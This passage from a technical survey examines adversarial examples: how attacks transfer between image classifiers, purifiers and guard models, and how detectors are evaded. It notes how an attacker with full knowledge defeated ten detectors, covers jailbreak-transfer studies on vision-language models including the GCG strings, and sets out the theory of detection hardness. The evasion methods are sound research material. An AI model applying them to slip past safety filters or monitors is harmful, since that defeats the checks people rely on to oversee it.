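| Standard | Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |
| Adversarially trained | Standard | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |

Adversarially trained targets withstood most attacks from standard surrogates but few from other adversarially trained models. Against these targets, attacks from the adversarially trained version of a surrogate were more effective than those from the standard version in all 32 comparisons. Against standard targets, they were more effective in 27 of 32, and four of the five exceptions were pairs with related designs, such as two sizes of the same network. Awad and colleagues attribute the advantage to adversarially trained models relying on the same visible parts of an object.

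The effect also appeared between different designs, though it was weaker. Among adversarially trained models, attacks from one convolutional network reduced another's accuracy to 9.0% on average. Attacks from convolutional networks reduced the vision transformer's accuracy to 19.3%, and attacks from the vision transformer reduced the convolutional networks' accuracy to 23.8%.

However, these targets were not very robust. They were trained against changes of up to 2 levels per pixel, while the attack could change each pixel by up to 16 levels. Even when limited to 5 levels, a direct PGD attack reduced the accuracy of each of the 36 adversarially trained models to between 2.8% and 12.8%. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which surrogates produce widely transferable attacks, but weaker evidence about what a well-defended target can withstand.

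### Ordinary errors that look like transfer

Some papers report the target's error rate on adversarial images as the transfer rate. This also counts images that the target would have misclassified without any attack. In the second row of the table, the targets misclassify 51.9% of adversarial images, but they misclassify 35.7% of unaltered images, so the attack raises the error rate by only about 16 percentage points.

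*Defense That Attacks* describes attacks from adversarially trained surrogates as stronger against adversarially trained targets than against standard ones, because accuracy falls to 13.2% instead of 26.6%. But the adversarially trained targets also start from a lower accuracy, and both groups lose about the same number of percentage points (51.2 and 51.7). The attacks are stronger against the adversarially trained targets only if the loss is measured as a share of the answers that were correct before the attack.

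In *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, Acharya, Ayon and colleagues (2026) tested eight classifiers that decide whether a ballot bubble is blank or filled. They made adversarial examples for each classifier with an attack called ADBA, printed and scanned them, and ran the other seven classifiers on the scans. They define transferability as one minus accuracy.

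One target, a version of the VGG16 network that computes with pulses, has a transferability of exactly 50.0% for all seven sources. The result is the same in a digital test with half the budget, where no other target exceeds 3.4%. Real transfer would vary with the source and the budget. Half of the test images are blank bubbles and half are filled, so a classifier that always gave the same answer would score exactly 50%. A fixed fault in this model or its evaluation is therefore a more likely explanation than transfer. Excluding this target lowers the average over all pairs from 12.6% to 7.3%.

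Acharya and colleagues conclude that none of the classifiers they tested is completely robust, because none had a transferability of zero against every source. But transferability to the ordinary VGG16 network never exceeded 0.2%, and that network misclassified 1.7% of 1,000 clean scans. An error rate of 0.2% is therefore no evidence that an attack transferred.

### A common benchmark for transfer attacks

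Researchers have published many methods for making attacks transfer better, usually testing them on their own choice of models and settings. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than a hundred of these methods and compared those of the same type under the same conditions. Some newer methods did no better than established ones, which suggests that earlier comparisons were not always fair.

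The standard setting uses ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a budget of 16 and 1,000 images, with seven other standard models and five defences as targets. The table shows the share of altered images that each target misclassified under two attacks, I-FGSM and GRA. I-FGSM is a basic attack that takes many small steps, much as PGD does. GRA is one of the more successful methods that refine the gradient calculation.

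| Target | Basic attack | GRA |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, a convolutional network | 36.5% | 84.6% |
| Swin, a vision transformer | 15.7% | 70.9% |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 7.5% | 46.3% |
| Adversarially trained model | 39.7% | 49.7% |
| HGD, a network that removes noise | 5.9% | 73.6% |
| Randomised smoothing, which adds random noise | 26.2% | 43.1% |
| NRP, a network that cleans the image | 42.3% | 75.4% |
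| DiffPure, which cleans the image with a diffusion model | 8.7% | 41.3% |

GRA, the better method, succeeds much more often than the basic attack against most targets. HGD stops nearly all of the basic attacks but fails on almost three quarters of those from GRA. A defence that does well against one transfer attack may therefore do badly against another from the same surrogate.

The basic attack's measured success rate is five times as high against the adversarially trained model as against ViT, probably because it includes ordinary errors. The 36 adversarially trained models of Awad and colleagues misclassify between 28% and 50% of unaltered ImageNet photographs, so a rate near 40% may include hardly any successful attacks. Comparing attacks on the same model is more useful, and replacing the basic attack with GRA adds only ten percentage points.

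Another weakness of the benchmark's averages is that they include the surrogate itself. The basic attack averages 27.7%, but that includes 99.6% on ResNet-50, where the attacker has full access. Its average on the other twelve targets is 21.7%. Excluding the surrogate lowers GRA's average less, from 67.9% to 65.4%. Neither GRA average shows that DiffPure still classified almost 59% of GRA's images correctly.

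### Smaller budgets

Changing every pixel by 16 levels can damage the content of an image. If it does, many models will misclassify the image for the same reason they misclassify a poor photograph, without sharing any particular weakness. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, therefore prefer a limit of 4 levels. They also aim to test only images that every system compared classifies correctly before the attack, so that ordinary errors aren't counted.

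The table shows average success rates from a repeat of the usual experiment, with a standard ResNet-50 as the surrogate and three other standard classifiers as targets. It covers plain PGD and OPS, the strongest of six specialised transfer attacks. In the targeted version, the attacker succeeds only if the target gives one particular wrong answer.

| Attacker's goal | Budget | PGD | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|
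| Any wrong answer | 16 | 6.2% | 71.9% |
| Any wrong answer | 4 | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| A particular wrong answer | 16 | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| A particular wrong answer | 4 | 0.0% | 0.3% |

At the smaller budget, the attacks still worked on the surrogate but failed to transfer to other models. OPS fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, on 96.4% of the images, counting any wrong answer as a success.

The choice of surrogate mattered as much as the choice of attack. With a budget of 16, plain PGD on an adversarially trained Swin network fooled four standard classifiers 78.5% of the time on average, more than OPS achieved from the standard ResNet-50. This agrees with Awad and colleagues' findings. At a budget of 4, the advantage can be small. Attacks from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled a standard ResNet-50 on 5.6% of images, and attacks in the opposite direction succeeded on 0.4%. A shared architecture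 is therefore not enough to produce transfer.

### Transfer between similar defences

Wang, Zheng and colleagues mainly asked whether breaking one defence also breaks others of the same kind. Their first group was four adversarially trained classifiers with different architectures. At a budget of 4, direct PGD attacks succeeded on 14.2% to 42.0% of images, depending on the classifier. Transferred PGD attacks succeeded on 1.4% to 13.6%, averaging 5.8%. Transferred OPS attacks did about as well, averaging 5.9%.

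These rates are far below those in *Defense That Attacks*, partly because the budget is four times smaller. The targets also appear to be much more robust. A direct PGD attack with a budget of 4 cost their adversarially trained ResNet-50 32% of its correct answers. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 of Awad and colleagues lost 78% at the same budget. (The comparison is approximate, because the two teams used different images and numbers of steps.)

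A robust target has a low transfer rate even if it shares every weakness of the surrogate, because few attacks of any kind succeed on it. To allow for this, Wang, Zheng and colleagues also divide the transfer rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the same target. For attacks transferred from the adversarially trained Swin network to the adversarially trained vision transformer, this gives 13.6/42.0, or 32%. This ratio measures how much of a direct attack's success remains without access to the target. It doesn't measure how often the target fails, so it can be high even when the error rate is low.

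The second group was purifiers, which alter an image before it reaches the classifier to remove any perturbation. Some blur or compress the image, while others add noise and then clean the image with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. The attacker computed a PGD attack through one fast diffusion purifier and the classifier behind it, then tried the resulting images on eight other purifiers.

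Transfer rates were high here. With a budget of 4, the attack succeeded on 58.0% of images for the most resistant purifier, a diffusion method called ContrastDiff, and on 96.2% for a filter that adds noise and blurs the image. An ordinary PGD attack, which ignores the purifier, succeeded on only 5.0% to 32.8%. The average across the eight purifiers is 79.5%. The paper reports 80.4% because it includes the classifier without a purifier.

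These figures include some errors that the attack did not cause, even though the images were filtered. The classifier was right on 100% of the unaltered test images without a purifier but on only 87.0% to 97.8% with one, so purification itself causes errors on 2% to 13% of the images. For ContrastDiff the share is 4.6%, which means most of its 58.0% figure must come from the attack.

### Targets that share a component

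All the purifiers in this experiment stood in front of the same ResNet-50 classifier. The attacker had full access to that classifier and needed only to get the perturbation past an unfamiliar purifier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues kept the classifier fixed to isolate the effect of the purifiers, but this makes the attack easier than it would be if both parts were unfamiliar.

They argue that the shared classifier does not make transfer inevitable. When they computed the attack through a simple averaging filter, it succeeded on only 7.4% of images against DiffPure, compared with 63.6% when they used the diffusion purifier. The surrogate purifier therefore matters, but this comparison does not show how well the stronger attack would work on a purifier in front of a different classifier, so the high rates may depend on the shared one.

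A third experiment used LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. A vision encoder turns the picture into numbers, which connecting layers pass to a language model that writes the answer. The researchers changed only the encoder. With a budget of 4, attacks built on one robust encoder succeeded on 6.0% to 11.8% of questions when the target used a different robust encoder. Attacks built on the standard encoder, CLIP, succeeded on at most 0.6% of questions when the target used a robust encoder.

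Dividing by the direct success rate can hide how rarely an attack succeeds, as the robust encoders show. Attacks on the FARE encoder succeeded on 11.6% of questions when transferred to another encoder, SimCLIP, while direct attacks on SimCLIP succeeded on 12.8%. The ratio is 91%, but the target still answered 88% of the questions correctly under the transferred attacks.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues found evidence that some similar defences fail together, which matters to an organisation that relies on a secret version of a publicly known method. They did not test whether attacks transfer between different kinds of defence, such as from an adversarially trained classifier to a purifier.

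### Safety filters and models with image input

Many services use a separate guard model to screen requests before the main model receives them. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that make such a model reject harmless pictures. They tested four guard models that take both images and text: Llama Guard 3 Vision, LLaVA-Guard, Qwen-Guard and ShieldVLM. An attack succeeds if the guard model flags an altered harmless picture as unsafe when it comes with a realistic user request.

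With a budget of 16, the attacks succeeded 75.6% to 85.9% of the time on the model they were made for and 0.7% to 3.7% of the time on the other three. Attacks made for Llama Guard 3 Vision, for example, succeeded 3.7% of the time on Qwen-Guard and 0.9% on LLaVA-Guard. The four models flagged at most 0.4% of the unaltered pictures, so ordinary errors contributed very little to these results.

Shi and colleagues attribute the low transfer to the models' different vision encoders. They also had no reason to seek transfer, since their hypothetical attacker may run a competing service and would prefer its own guard model to keep working. The experiment therefore shows that a strong attack on one guard model need not affect others, but it doesn't show how well an attack designed to transfer would work.

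*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) covers more than 40 models that take images and text. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with requests it should refuse. The researchers looked for single images that would jailbreak many models across many requests. Despite considerable effort, they found no image that transferred broadly.

The researchers found partial transfer between models that started from identical parameters, when the target had received additional training or training data. Transfer failed when one model was trained in one stage and the other in two. The researchers infer that the way a model passes image information to its language component is critical. They also suggest that an image may give an attacker too many values to adjust, making it easy to find a solution that works on only one model.

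Text attacks had transferred better in earlier work. The same paper cites GCG, a method that generated text strings that jailbroke GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard without access to their parameters. This is a clear case of transfer between language models, but those systems date from 2023 and have since been replaced, so it does not establish a success rate for current ones. The failure to find images that transfer also does not prove that none exist, since another search method might succeed.

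### Whether any attack defeats every tested defender

The table gives the success rate of one strong attack from each experiment against the target that resisted it best. It doesn't use averages because an average can be high even when one target resists almost every attempt. The figures for the first two rows and the ballot classifiers are error rates, so they may include errors the targets would have made without an attack.

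| Experiment | Budget | Most resistant target | Success or error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues, 16 classifiers | 16 | Standard EfficientNetV2-L | 61% |
| Wang, Ge and colleagues, 12 models and defences | 16 | DiffPure | 41% |
| Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 8 purifiers with a shared classifier | 4 | ContrastDiff | 58% |
| Wang, Zheng and colleagues, adversarially trained classifiers | 4 | Swin-B | 5% |
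| Wang, Zheng and colleagues, LLaVA with different encoders | 4 | CLIP | 2.4% |
| Shi and colleagues, guard models | 16 | LLaVA-Guard or ShieldVLM | at most 0.9% |
| Acharya and colleagues, printed ballots | 16 | VGG16 | 0.2% |

The attack in the first row comes from an adversarially trained EfficientNet-B0. It raises the error rates of all sixteen targets well above what a strong transferable attack would need. That threshold is twice the ordinary error rate, or about 31%, since the most accurate of these classifiers misclassifies 15.7% of unaltered photographs. The adversarially trained targets have error rates of at least 83%, even higher than that of EfficientNetV2-L.

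Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a universal attack, but it includes no defender trained to resist changes of the size the attacker makes. The purifiers in the third row also all fail, but they share a classifier that the attacker has full access to. The adversarially trained classifiers in the fourth row share no such part and withstand most direct attacks at the same budget. Even the best surrogate's attack fails on about 95% of images against the most resistant of these classifiers.

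Combining different models can also stop an attack that fools each of them separately. Acharya and colleagues tested eight combinations of two to six ballot classifiers. The classifiers in each combination had to agree on an answer. In their digital test, no ADBA example got past any combination at a budget of 8 or 16.

So no attack in these experiments has beaten a varied set of defenders that includes models that can resist direct attacks of the same size. The targets also did not train after seeing the attack, which the stricter definition allows them to do.

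## Detection, and how rare strong attacks should be

A strong transferable attack must cause errors using inputs that no test of a given size can distinguish from ordinary data. Most research on detecting adversarial examples addresses the narrower question of whether a particular detector can withstand an attacker who knows how it works.

### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

By 2017, many researchers had stopped trying to classify adversarial examples correctly and were trying to reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker:

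- one who does not know that there is a detector and attacks only the classifier,
- one who knows the type of detector and its training method, but not its parameters,
- one who knows everything, including the parameters.

The attacker with full knowledge defeated all ten detectors. Five of them added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

The basic method for evading a detector treats "adversarial" as one more class. If the classifier has ten classes, the attacker builds a combined network with eleven outputs, where the eleventh is the largest whenever the detector would raise an alarm. An ordinary attack on the combined network then finds images that the classifier gets wrong and the detector misses. One detector caught 98% of the attacks on MNIST when the attacker ignored it, but none when the attacker used the combined network. The average length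 of the change to the image rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

An attacker without the detector's parameters can rely on transfer. Carlini and Wagner trained two detectors of another type, each on half of MNIST. Attacks that evaded one also evaded the other 84% of the time, or 98% of the time when the changes to the image were 28% larger.

Another detector relied on the black borders of MNIST images, which typical attacks alter. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such borders, and the detector found no difference between adversarial and ordinary images in that dataset.

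One detector looked fairly robust at first. It runs the network many times with random parts switched off and flags the image if the answers vary. The combined-network attack failed against it, as the detector still caught 60% of the images. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to the scale of the detector's score, which made the attack's search work badly, and broke the detector with a different loss function.

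### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Some recent detectors work well on types of attack they were not trained on. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes one that was trained on PGD examples and also performed well on four other attack methods. Those methods don't take the detector into account, so this result applies only to the least informed of the three attackers.

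In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a detector to resist attackers who know how it works. The detector, called the verifier, is a second network that starts as a copy of the classifier. During training, PGD searches for images that fool both the classifier and the current verifier, and the verifier learns the correct labels of these images. In use, the system rejects an image if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's answer. The threshold lets through about 95% of ordinary images.

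They then attacked the classifier and the verifier together. The table shows the share of successful attacks on the classifier that also got past the verifier.

| Dataset | PGD, up to 8 levels per pixel | Attack with a limit on total length |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 57% | 96% |
| SVHN, house numbers | 57% | 95% |
| STL-10, larger photographs | 51% | 38% |

The second attack is a version of Carlini and Wagner's that was not used to train the verifier. It limits the L2 length of the perturbation to 3.0, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels gives a length of only about 1.7, so the second attack could make larger changes there. A standard STL-10 image has nine times as many pixels, so the same change has a length of 5.2, which is above the limit. This may be why the second attack did worse on STL-10.

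*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports better figures for a detector that checks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. Under the paper's own adaptive attack, the detector caught 64% to 73% of attacks on three adversarially trained classifiers. One of these classifiers alone classified only 6.8% of the attacked images correctly. With the detector, the system either classified the image correctly or flagged the attack in 77.4% of cases.

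A strong transferable attack sends a whole batch of inputs, so tests on batches match its definition more closely than tests on single inputs. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming images with a set of known ordinary ones. It measures how much the two sets differ, then shuffles images between them many times, measuring the difference again after each shuffle. It raises an alarm if the original difference is larger than almost all of the shuffled ones, which keeps false alarms at a chosen rate.

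The result depends heavily on what the test measures. The 2017 test that needed only 10 to 100 inputs compared averages calculated from the images themselves, and Carlini and Wagner's attack evaded it on CIFAR-10 even with 10,000 images. Zhou and colleagues applied the same kind of measure to a classifier's internal features. That version caught 59% of batches of 20 adversarial images, 78% of batches of 50 and 91% of batches of 100, though the images may not have come from the same attack. Their own method also measures how widely the features spread and how they respond to random noise. They report that it caught almost every batch of ten adversarial images made with a budget of 4 levels, and that it withstood an adaptive attack.

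Zhou and colleagues point out that such a test can react to any change in the data, even a harmless one. For example, the test might raise an alarm if a service's users began uploading more photographs taken at night. The definition of a strong transferable attack avoids this problem because ordinary data always come from the same distribution D. Real defenders must tolerate some change in D, which makes real attacks harder to detect.

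### Detecting is nearly as hard as classifying

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that any detector that withstands all changes up to a distance ε can be used to construct a classifier that withstands all changes up to ε/2.

The idea comes from error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender repeats each bit five times. It takes five flips to turn 00000 into 11111, so the receiver can detect up to four flips, but a majority vote can correct only up to two.

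For images, the detector is a classifier that may also reject. It withstands changes to an image if it answers the original correctly and, for every image within ε of the original, either gives the same correct answer or rejects. Suppose an attacker has moved the original by at most ε/2. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the altered image. If it gives an answer, use that answer.
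2. If it rejects, search all images within ε/2 of the altered one for an image that the detector accepts, and use the answer for that image.

The search always succeeds, because the original image is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. The answer is also correct, because any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original. By a similar argument, a classifier that withstands changes up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector for changes up to ε. The detector rejects every image that has a differently classified image within ε/2.

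The second step may be impossible to carry out. If each value in a CIFAR-10 image can change by up to 4 levels either way, there are about 10²⁹³¹ images to search, and the search is generally intractable for a neural network. Tramèr ignores the computation this takes because he argues that robust classifiers are limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computation. Adversarial training can reach 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images, but the resulting classifiers fail on many new ones. The construction needs no additional data, so if a detector implies a classifier far more robust than any known, even one too slow to run, a weak evaluation is the more likely explanation for the detector's reported results.

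One paper, for example, claimed 75% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 detector against changes of length 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at length 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Of the 14 detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 had claimed results that implied classifiers much more robust than the best known, and most of the 14 papers had not tested attackers who adapt to the detector. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier stops about 43% of PGD attacks of up to 8 levels on CIFAR-10, which is not implausible in this way because the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 79% at 4 levels.

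Tramèr's proof concerns single images, but the same argument works for batches. Suppose a test raises an alarm on every batch in which changes of up to ε cause many errors. To classify a batch with changes of up to ε/2, one could search for a nearby batch that passes the test and use the classifier's answers for that batch. A batch test that withstood every attacker would therefore imply a robust, though very slow, way to classify batches.

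The search's running time matters much more for strong transferable attacks, because their definition limits the defender's computation. Tramèr notes that his result does not extend the hardness proofs of Bubeck, Garg and their colleagues from classifiers to detectors, because an efficient detector for their tasks would imply only an inefficient classifier, which those proofs allow. In the signature task of Garg and colleagues, for example, a defender can quickly detect tampering by checking the signature, whether or not anyone can recover the right answer. A proof that efficient defenders cannot correctly classify an attacker's inputs therefore does not show that they cannot detect those inputs.

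### One detector or every detector

In most evaluations of detectors, researchers fix a detector and the attacker then looks for images that pass it. With a strong transferable attack, the attacker commits to the attack first, and it must then pass every test of size S_B, including tests designed to recognise it.

Whether the attacker or the detector moves last can decide the result. The MNIST detector that caught 98% of attacks moved last, since it had been trained on examples of the same attack method. It caught none when the attacker moved last.

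The definition also requires much less of a detector than practice does. A useful detector must catch most attacks with few false alarms, but under the definition attacks count as detectable if some test flags them noticeably more or less often than ordinary data. In the earlier example, the permitted difference is 1 percentage point. The first three rows of the table come from Carlini and Wagner and the last two from Vashagh and Razavi-Far, all on CIFAR-10.

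| Detector | Who moves last | Alarms on attacks | Alarms on ordinary images | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on adversarial examples | Detector | 70% | 40% | 30 |
| Network that reads the classifier's inner layers | Detector | 81% | 28% | 53 |
| Linear test on an inner layer | Detector | 56% | 40% | 16 |
| Verifier, PGD | Attacker | 39% | 5% | 34 |
| Verifier, attack with a limit on total length | Attacker | 2.7% | 5% | −2.3 |

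The first three detectors are useless in practice because they reject more than a quarter of ordinary images, but any one of them would disprove undetectability.

In the last row, the detector flags attack images less often than ordinary ones, but a different threshold would work better. A random attack image gets a more suspicious score than a random ordinary image 64.5% of the time. If no threshold flagged attack images at a rate more than 15 percentage points above the rate for ordinary images, this figure could be at most ½ + 0.15 − 0.15²/2, or about 63.9%. So some threshold must give a gap of more than 15 points.

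In a batch of 1,600 attack images, that threshold would flag at least 240 more images than in an ordinary batch, while chance typically changes the count by about 20. An attacker who alters only one image in ten still raises the classifier's error rate from about 7% to about 16%, above the limit of 14%. The threshold would then flag about 24 more images than usual, which gives a test with an advantage of about 0.45.

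The attacker could respond by matching the whole range of the verifier's scores instead of only staying below one threshold. The verifier would then be useless at any threshold, but a defender could still use other tests.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues do not expect detectors to share weaknesses the way purifiers do, because they see a detector as just another binary classifier. Carlini and Wagner's two detectors did share weaknesses, but both came from the same training method. *RAID* (2025) tests a different kind of detector, one that recognises AI-generated images, and finds that attacks transfer mostly between detectors of similar design. Among those built on the CLIP encoder, at least 77.6% of the attacks made on one also worked on another. An attacker who knows all seven detectors in the study could optimise an attack against all of them, but it might still fail against an eighth.

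The encrypted points on the circle avoid this problem because the encryption is secure against every test of the permitted size, including tests nobody has designed yet.

### The case that strong attacks are rare

None of the strong transferable attacks described so far works on an established practical task. There are three reasons to expect that few natural tasks have one:

1. The examples based on cryptography deliberately put encryption, or something like it, into the data.
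2. Attacks on real models depend on similarities between the models.
3. A natural task with a strong attack could supply hard problems of the kind that cryptographers otherwise construct on purpose.

The first reason is persuasive for photographs, but other kinds of data contain encryption. Suppose a virus scanner labels programs as harmful or harmless, and 10% of ordinary programs contain code encrypted under a password the scanner doesn't have. If almost all of this code is harmless, a scanner that labels these programs harmless will rarely be wrong.

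An attacker could now encrypt harmful code in a random half of the programs that contain encrypted code. A batch of 1,600 programs would contain about 160 with encrypted code, about 80 of them harmful. Every scanner would get about 80 of the 160 wrong, well above the limit of 32. If the encryption is secure and the visible parts look the same, no small test could detect the change. This is the public-key attack of Gluch and colleagues in a more familiar setting. Whether real software meets these conditions is an empirical question.

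Strong attacks can also arise from a shortage of data alone, as in the earlier example of random strings with reversed labels. Suppose a classifier must label payment card numbers as stolen or not, and 0.5% are stolen. A classifier that always answers "not stolen" is wrong 0.5% of the time. An attacker collects 800 stolen numbers and mixes them with 800 ordinary ones. If the digits are unrelated to theft, every defender without records of these cards will get about 800 wrong. Attacks of this kind may be fairly common in tasks that depend on records, so the argument that strong attacks are rare is more convincing for attacks that exploit limits on computation.

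The experiments support the second reason. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, MI-FGSM attacks made on ResNet-50 succeeded on average 50% of the time on three other convolutional networks and 23% of the time on four vision transformers. With GRA, a better method, the averages were 83% and 63%, so the difference between designs depends partly on the attack method. Both methods also follow the gradients of a single model, which makes them likely to find weaknesses that similar models share, so the results are weak evidence about attacks that work in other ways.

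Failure to find a strong attack is weak evidence that none exists. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the detector with random parts switched off failed only because its loss function was badly scaled. Standard methods also search for inputs that fool particular models, not for an attacker that no defender can beat. Głuch and colleagues published their definition in 2024, so researchers have had little time to look.

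The third reason is the strongest. Under the earlier sketch, a strong attack gives one-way functions if the task has a short description and the attack beats every polynomial-size defender. If such an attack existed for photographs, they would be a new foundation for cryptography, which would greatly surprise Degwekar and colleagues. Their expectation could still be wrong, because hard problems can arise without a designer. Mathematicians studied factoring whole numbers long before anyone used it in cryptography.

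An attack that beats only defenders up to a fixed size would be much less surprising, because it gives no one-way function.

Tramèr argues that people appear to recognise slightly altered photographs reliably, so some efficient natural process must be able to do it. Small changes to photographs are therefore unlikely to create computationally hard problems. This argument does not apply to inputs that people also get wrong, which the strong definition allows, or to tasks such as spotting harmful code, where people have no special ability.

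None of these studies measures how often tasks have strong attacks, and it is not obvious what to count. Gluch and colleagues can add an attack to any classification task by attaching an encrypted bit, so every task without an attack has a closely related task with one. A useful estimate would need a list of tasks that people care about. For each task, researchers would have to find a strong attack or prove that there is none. The defence for classes of limited VC dimension provides such a proof only for fairly simple tasks.

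It is reasonable to guess that strong attacks are rare when they can make only small changes to photographs, but this guess has much less support for software, records and other data whose correct labels may depend on hidden information.

### Larger models and similar representations

Głuch and colleagues expect attacks to transfer more in future if the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is right. Separately trained image models would increasingly agree about which pictures are similar as the models grew, and they would share more weaknesses.

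They read such transfer as a sign of computationally harder tasks. They also suggest that harder tasks may partly explain the convergence, because models that solve increasingly difficult problems might have to represent the world in similar ways. They leave this unproven, as an idea for future work.

The theorem that strong attacks yield EFID pairs requires the attacks to be undetectable, and shared representations do not make them so. Two copies of one network have identical representations, so every attack on one works on the other, however easy the task is. For example, a thousand copies of Nakkiran's ResNet18 that memorised wrong labels would all fail on the same altered images, while a simple linear classifier would classify them correctly.

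Similar representations might even make attacks easier to detect. If an attack shifts the internal features of one model in an unusual way, it may cause a similar shift in others. A test on features, like that of Zhou and colleagues, might then work for many models with little adjustment. This is speculative too, but researchers could compare the two possibilities by attacking models of increasing size, training new detectors on each attack, and measuring both the transfer rate and the detectors' advantage. The suggestion by Głuch and colleagues would gain support if the transfer rate rose while the best advantage fell towards zero, but not if only the transfer rate rose.

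### What a convincing demonstration would have to show

Suppose a research team claims a strong transferable attack on a real task, such as finding tumours in medical scans. The team would have to show several things:

1. The correct labels come from a source independent of the models, such as a biopsy, and cover every input that the attacker sends.
2. The attacker's method is public and fixed before the defenders start training. Only its random choices stay secret.
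3. The defenders include many designs, with at least as much computing power as the attacker. They can train on labelled samples and on examples of the attack.
4. Every defender has an error rate above 2ε on the attacker's batches. A high average is not enough.
5. No detector raises alarms on the attacker's batches noticeably more or less often than on ordinary ones, even if its designers trained it on this attack.

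The last condition takes a lot of data to check. If a detector raises an alarm on about half of all batches, measuring the difference between its two alarm rates to within 1 percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 19,000 batches of each kind, or about 31 million scans of each kind at 1,600 scans per batch. Smaller batches would reduce the number of scans, but each detector would have fewer scans per batch to judge from.

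To claim that the task is computationally hard, the team would also have to rule out a shortage of data. It could repeat the experiment with defenders that have ten or a hundred times as many labelled scans. If their errors fell sharply, as they would for the stolen card numbers, scarce data would explain the attack. If their errors stayed high however much data they had, a computational limit would become more plausible, although poor training methods could also keep errors high.

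No experiment can test every circuit up to a given size, but a proof could cover them all by showing that any successful defender could be used to solve a problem already believed to be hard. The security proof for the encrypted circle does this for detection. Without such a proof, confidence would have to grow through years of failed attempts, as it did for factoring. The team could publish the attack as an open challenge. A single defender within the size limit would refute the claim if it reliably answered correctly or recognised the batches.
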